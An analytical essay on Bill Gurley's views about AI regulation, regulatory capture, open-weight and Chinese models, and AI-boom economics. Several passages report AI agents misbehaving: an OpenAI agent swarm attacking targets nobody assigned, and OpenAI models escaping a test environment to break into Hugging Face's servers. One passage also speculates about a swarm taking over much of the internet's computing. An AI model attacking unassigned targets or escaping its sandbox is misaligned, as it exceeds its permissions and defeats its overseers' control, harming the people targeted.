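In 2026 Anthropic, a leading lab, began asking for strong rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei, its CEO, said in January that transparency laws were the right place to start. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) reported that by June he wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models "in a narrow way". This is close to the pre-release approval Altman had rejected a year earlier.

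On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

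His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

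Gurley replied on X four days later, as reported in Eastmoney's *知名投资人警告：Anthropic CEO的AI监管设想存在缺陷* (2026). He wrote that he dislikes regulation because it is hard to design well and very easy to capture, but that anyone who insists on it should at least try to get the design right. He had recently studied the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and said investigators had found capture to be the central failure in both. He concluded that if safety is the main goal, the regulator must have power over the companies and be accountable for the result. He considered a friendly third party with many ties to the companies a structurally flawed choice, and told readers to ask Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who led the Japanese parliament's investigation of Fukushima.

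### Boeing and Fukushima

The Boeing crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft on the agency's behalf. A single faulty sensor could cause a new flight-control system to push the plane's nose down, and the FAA allowed Boeing to leave the system out of pilots' manuals.

A House committee that investigated the crashes listed Boeing's influence over the FAA among the causes. It also blamed commercial pressure, poor design assumptions and Boeing's concealment of information, so Gurley's summary gives capture too large a share of the blame. Pistor (2024), in *Will Boeing crash 'shareholder value'?*, attributes Boeing's safety failures to corporate governance that puts shareholders' returns first. Her explanation is compatible with Gurley's. Pressure for profit can explain why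 Boeing took risks, and the FAA's dependence on Boeing helps explain why the agency did not stop them.

Fukushima fits Gurley's account better. Kurokawa's commission called the 2011 accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tepco. The nuclear safety agency, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had let Tepco put off protection against severe accidents. Japan replaced the agency with a more independent one in 2012.

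Supervision was too weak in both disasters, and neither happened because regulation kept out a competitor. They fit the corrosive capture that many of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. In 2023 Gurley complained that rules protect incumbents and praised Silicon Valley's distance from Washington. In 2026 he still disliked regulation, but his examples led him to ask for a regulator with more power over the companies. In practice that regulator would have to be part of the government or have its backing, because nobody else can force a company to comply.

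The new position is better suited to a safety risk, but it raises a problem under Gurley's theory. If industries seek the state's power to coerce, as Stigler thought, a regulator that can stop a release is more valuable to capture than one that can only read reports. Separating the regulator from any ministry that promotes AI and giving it enough money to hire its own experts would both help, though neither would guarantee its independence.

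### Self-interest and the evaluators

Supporters of regulation shared Gurley's objection to the evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all of his proposals benefited Anthropic. Karpf wrote that supervisors can work inside banks only because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks heavily. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers matched the company's salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compared the plan to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

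Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already written about the risk that an outside checker might side with the company. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), he and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators, but warned that these regulators might help AI companies cheat on the government's goals because they would be selling their services to those companies. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

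Limits on the speed of progress could help incumbents more than the evaluators would. Suppose one company's models score 100 on a measure of ability and a rival's score 80. If each company may improve by at most 5 points a quarter, the leader can keep its 20-point lead indefinitely. If the government instead caps everyone's score at 110, the rival can catch up. The type of limit therefore matters a great deal to Anthropic, which Karpf described as winning the race. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, also warned that the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Because his stake in Anthropic would gain from such an oligopoly, his warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

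Amodei had already answered the general charge in August. According to Kahn, he said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks replied that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues for model approval. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, noting that although large chains find restaurant rules easier to follow, San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

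The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that compliance costs will crush small startups, but a weaker one to Sacks's point about delay, which would affect any newcomer whose models reached the frontier. The restaurant comparison does not help much on delay, because opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Frontier AI already has few competitors, so losing one would matter more.

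In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with testing, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. A law could give evaluators the government backing that Karpf and Gurley found missing, provided it also settled who can appoint and dismiss them. The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

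### Suspect motives and real dangers

Gurley is sceptical of the danger as well as the remedy. In May 2026 he was not persuaded that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would come. The labs' financial interests don't show whether he is right. A company that sells fire alarms profits when a city requires them, but the city should still consider how many people die in fires and whether a cheaper alarm would do.

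Critics of the labs sometimes look only at the motive. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used AI in a cyberattack, and a senator voiced alarm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", Fortune reported. Security researchers can investigate whether the attack happened and how much the AI contributed, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain. Meta released its own models openly at the time, so it had an interest in the answer too.

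The attacks by OpenAI's agents are stronger evidence than any executive's warning. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its security afterwards, a sacrifice for a company racing its competitors. The incident didn't involve superintelligence, so even a legislator who shares Gurley's doubts could use it to justify testing agents before release. Amodei's speed limits need more support because they depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve itself.

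## Open-source AI as the competition Gurley wants to protect

Gurley's warning about AI regulation is also a defence of open-source AI. According to Mollman, Gurley said in the 2023 talk that the leading companies were "spreading a negative open-source message" to the government because they knew open source was "their biggest threat". His example of a promising rival was Llama 2, which Meta had offered for download two months earlier.

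Most of the AI models Gurley calls open source are open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output, but usually keep the training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

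OpenAI's public statements in 2023 support only part of Gurley's charge. Altman told senators that he did not want to slow down open-source efforts, though they would still have to comply with some rules. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued against open-sourcing powerful AI and admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". But a company can keep its own models closed without asking the government to suppress anyone else's. By March 2025 Gurley had better grounds, because OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for controls on Chinese competitors. *Innovation not litigation* (Malik, 2025) quotes his reply that American AI companies should innovate instead of "begging for protection from competition".

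### Free building blocks

Gurley takes his economic case from the writer Matt Ridley, who argues that most progress happens when ideas meet and combine. In *Bill Gurley* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Tom Bilyeu, Gurley describes a farmer who goes to market and tells another farmer how to double a crop. The first farmer can share the advice for free, and the second farmer's whole community becomes more prosperous. The story leaves out why companies keep secrets. If both farmers sell to the same buyers, the larger harvest lowers the price the first farmer can charge.

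A startup buying AI wants a lower price. Suppose a closed lab spends $1 billion training a model, then spends $1 on computing for every million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and charges $10 for them. If a rival publishes an equally good model, any cloud company can run it, and competition among them pushes the price towards $1. The monthly bill for a startup that uses a billion tokens a month then falls from $10,000 to little more than $1,000.

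Gurley calls this pure competition, and told Bilyeu that under it marginal revenue equals marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. That is also true of a profit-maximising monopolist. Pure competition differs from monopoly in that the price also equals marginal cost.

Gurley adds in his May 2026 P3 Institute essay, *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy*, that customers can run an open model on their own computers, adapt it and change suppliers. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

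At $1, though, nobody recovers the $1 billion spent on training. Gurley answers that a company can profit from technology it gives away, often because doing so weakens a rival. Google gave away Kubernetes, software for running applications across many servers, when Amazon led the cloud market. Customers adopted it so widely that Amazon had to support it. Other companies sell services around free software. Gurley told Bilyeu that Benchmark had cashed in investments in more than ten open-source companies, and his essay lists Red Hat, MySQL and Elastic among those it backed. These returns are good evidence that such businesses can work, and they also give him a reason to favor them. But Red Hat could sell services around software that many other people had written, whereas training an AI model requires chips that somebody has to pay for.

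A company that opens a model for strategic reasons can close the next one when those reasons change. Gurley describes how Google regained control of Android by reserving its app store and maps for phones that ran an approved version. Meta, once the most vocal American advocate of open weights, released a closed frontier model in April 2026.

Gurley also expects open-source AI to be better and more secure, reasoning that if enough people look at a program, someone will find every bug. Openness does help with AI models, because outsiders can test and retrain them, but it helps less than it did with Linux. Nobody can read a model's parameters for faults the way programmers read and correct ordinary software, and outsiders cannot rebuild a model without its training data.

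### Patents and the cost of research

Gurley also suspects that the patent system is a waste of time, though he told Bilyeu this view was probably on a "wild edge". He argues that patents slow the spread of ideas and may be related to regulatory capture. He responds to the objection that inventors need a reward by saying that academics and open-source contributors develop new ideas without immediate payment.

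His examples cover work that is cheap or that somebody else funds. Universities pay academics, and many open-source programmers work for companies that use the software. A new medicine needs trials that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a competitor who copies the drug without repeating the trials can charge far less. Without patents or public money, few companies would run them.

Training a frontier model raises the same problem. Gurley told Ferriss that backing a new model company would take "a billion dollar angel investment". AI labs protect that spending more through secrecy than through patents, so abolishing patents would change little for them, but publishing their weights would give away much of what they had paid for.

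### China's open models

Gurley counts about ten well-funded Chinese developers that publish their models and learn from one another's releases. In *The Mistakes Even Experts Miss* (2026), an interview for the Knowledge Project podcast, he said this system could innovate far faster than the American one. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, also describes a diverse group of developers.

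He gives state policy much of the credit. His essay notes that China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 was the first to include open source, and that the next plan, approved in March 2026, commits the country to growing open-source communities. Fortune (2026) disputes that there was a grand strategy and argues that American export controls kept Chinese labs from the best chips, so the labs had to find more efficient designs and compete by offering cheap, open models. Both explanations may be partly right. But the more Chinese openness depends on the state, the less it resembles the free competition Gurley praises, and the more easily Beijing could end it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, though, and Webster's *Will China Crack Down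 on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the releases have continued.

In TBPN's *Full Interview* (2026), Gurley warned that heavy American regulation could put "a fence around the US" while China served the rest of the world. He said the fence had been around China during the growth of the internet. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Chinese models already lead American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Downloads show which models interest developers, though not how much people use them.

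Free models can also create a new incumbent. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach of giving away the weights, selling the products around them, and profiting from customers' dependence with Huawei's approach in telecommunications. But a customer who holds the weights can move them to another cloud company, which is much easier than replacing a telephone network.

### The July 2026 dispute

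Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights 11 days later. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had recently become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called it "a very good model" but objected to where open weights might lead. He wrote that they were "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models, and that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure" (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Ball was also "personally surprised" that China allowed the release of such capable models, although he "might be fine" with this level of risk (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*).

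Ball's most contentious remark was a prediction that the Trump administration would decide to create regulatory risk around Chinese open models, and that most American companies would then avoid them even without a ban. IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, says he later explained that this was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that he supports open source until AI becomes too dangerous.

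David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, said it was unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon. He accused the closed labs of wanting their open rivals removed, and Brad Gerstner, Gurley's former podcast co-host, supported him. Gurley shared a Washington Post article that treated open models as the market's response to high margins. Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish the weights of its K3 model. Demand had overwhelmed the company's computers, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on theirs.

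Ball's post does not prove Sacks's charge, since predicting that a government will frighten customers away is different from asking it to. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that OpenAI also joined Google, SpaceX and Amazon in backing a letter from 179 AI companies that urged officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* suggests that OpenAI could sign in public and pursue the opposite in private with little downside. That is possible, but establishing it would take evidence of the private lobbying.

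Anthropic's position was more restrictive. Amodei said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but he wanted mandatory safety testing, export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight...*).

Gurley had written that open source lets Chinese companies avoid accusations of stealing intellectual property. But on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an Anthropic model at industrial scale, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Ball doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, but if Kratsios is right, K3's low price partly reflects research that Anthropic paid for. Gurley was suspicious of similar claims in February. He asked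 TBPN's hosts why the labs were not tracking who used their services, and feared that the labs were publicising the problem to encourage regulation. Stout agrees that the labs are best placed to stop distillation, because they can see the accounts, payments and patterns of queries.

Mozilla reports that by September Washington had debated a ban on Chinese models and decided against it. Official pressure can still discourage companies from using them, as Ball predicted. In April, two House committees demanded information from Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. A ban would also be hard to define. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved. Gurley has a similar worry about outlawing any model with Chinese "ancestry".

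### The safety case against open weights

Sutskever said in 2023 that it would at some point be "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with openly released models. He expected everyone to see within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. The July letter shows that much of the industry still disagrees, but models have become far more capable since he spoke, so the possible harm has grown.

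A lab that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and correct a fault for every user at once. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Users can then retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it unobserved. If researchers discover a year later that the model can help someone make a weapon, the developer cannot recall the copies. Even if only one in a million people wants to cause mass harm, a model that ten million people can run would be available to about ten such people. Özcan argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that, without substantial progress on safeguards, each release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

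R Street Institute reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to strip the safety controls from a free open-weight model. This shows interest in misuse, but it is weaker evidence than an attack. OpenAI disclosed that its closed models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. That serious intrusion shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee control. It also strengthens the case for caution about open models, because they tend to match closed ones some months later and no company could shut down every copy.

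Defenders can use open models too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that anyone can examine them, and that the guardrails on closed models can prevent security teams from finding and patching holes. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, while cheap local models might. These replies are strong where defenders can act quickly, but weaker for a hospital that takes months to install a fix. They don't apply to biological weapons, which no software patch can stop.

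The safety case therefore supports testing a model before its developer publishes the weights, since nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. It is a much weaker argument for an American ban on Chinese models, because an attacker could download the weights anyway and only China can prevent Moonshot from publishing them. The ban would mainly affect companies that obey the law, including the startups Gurley wants to help.

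### How far open models trail

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Gurley wrote in May that no credible Western company was competing at the open frontier, and he singled out Amazon for its absence. He forecast that without such a competitor, Chinese models would become the global default by 2030. Ergo weakens that forecast.

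When open models are close behind closed ones, customers get strong competition. In September Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. The gap also limits how long a closed lab can charge for being ahead. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until an open model matches it. A 12-month lead brings in $6 billion, but a three-month lead brings in $1.5 billion, half the training cost.

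Ball worries that open weights will eliminate the investment that frontier AI needs. Stout replies that Ball cannot claim this and also claim that the frontier is valuable. Both could be true, however, if a developer's lead is valuable but ends before the developer recovers its investment, and this is the serious version of Ball's worry.

The gap also gives defenders time. If a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw in January, an open model may be able to by July or August. Software companies can use the closed model to find and fix those flaws before then. A mandatory three-month review before release would give them longer, but it would also extend Ergo's lag from six months to nine.

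### Competition in an AI boom

Investors have so far kept funding leading AI companies even though their leads are short. Dubach reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon. Gurley sees speculation in the AI boom but does not think the technology is a fad. He draws on Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological revolutions, who found that real waves of technology bring bubbles because people who get rich quickly attract speculators. He told Bilyeu that a correction might not come for another five years.

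Gurley is particularly uneasy about circular deals, in which a company gives a customer money that the customer then spends on its products. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which agreed to buy Microsoft's services. The chip maker Nvidia funded the cloud company CoreWeave and agreed to buy any services CoreWeave had left unsold, Gurley told Ferriss. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on that company's computers, the cloud company reports $5 billion in sales that it financed itself. Gurley objects that the lab would not otherwise have spent the money, so the sales exaggerate growth. The investor does get a stake in the lab, which may prove valuable. But these deals also help a few labs pay for training that an independent startup could never afford, which creates a barrier to entry even without regulation.

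The labs have also moved into their customers' markets. Anthropic supplied the models behind Cursor and then launched a competing coding tool. Gurley sees this as a sign that the labs feared they could not protect a business that only supplied models, because customers kept switching, sometimes to Chinese open models. He advises founders to stay far away from whatever OpenAI or Anthropic plans to do next. "No one wants all their token usage on a single company," he told Newcomer in June 2026. An open model lets Cursor's maker, Anysphere, run the product without buying from its competitor, though it still has to compete with a lab that has far more money.
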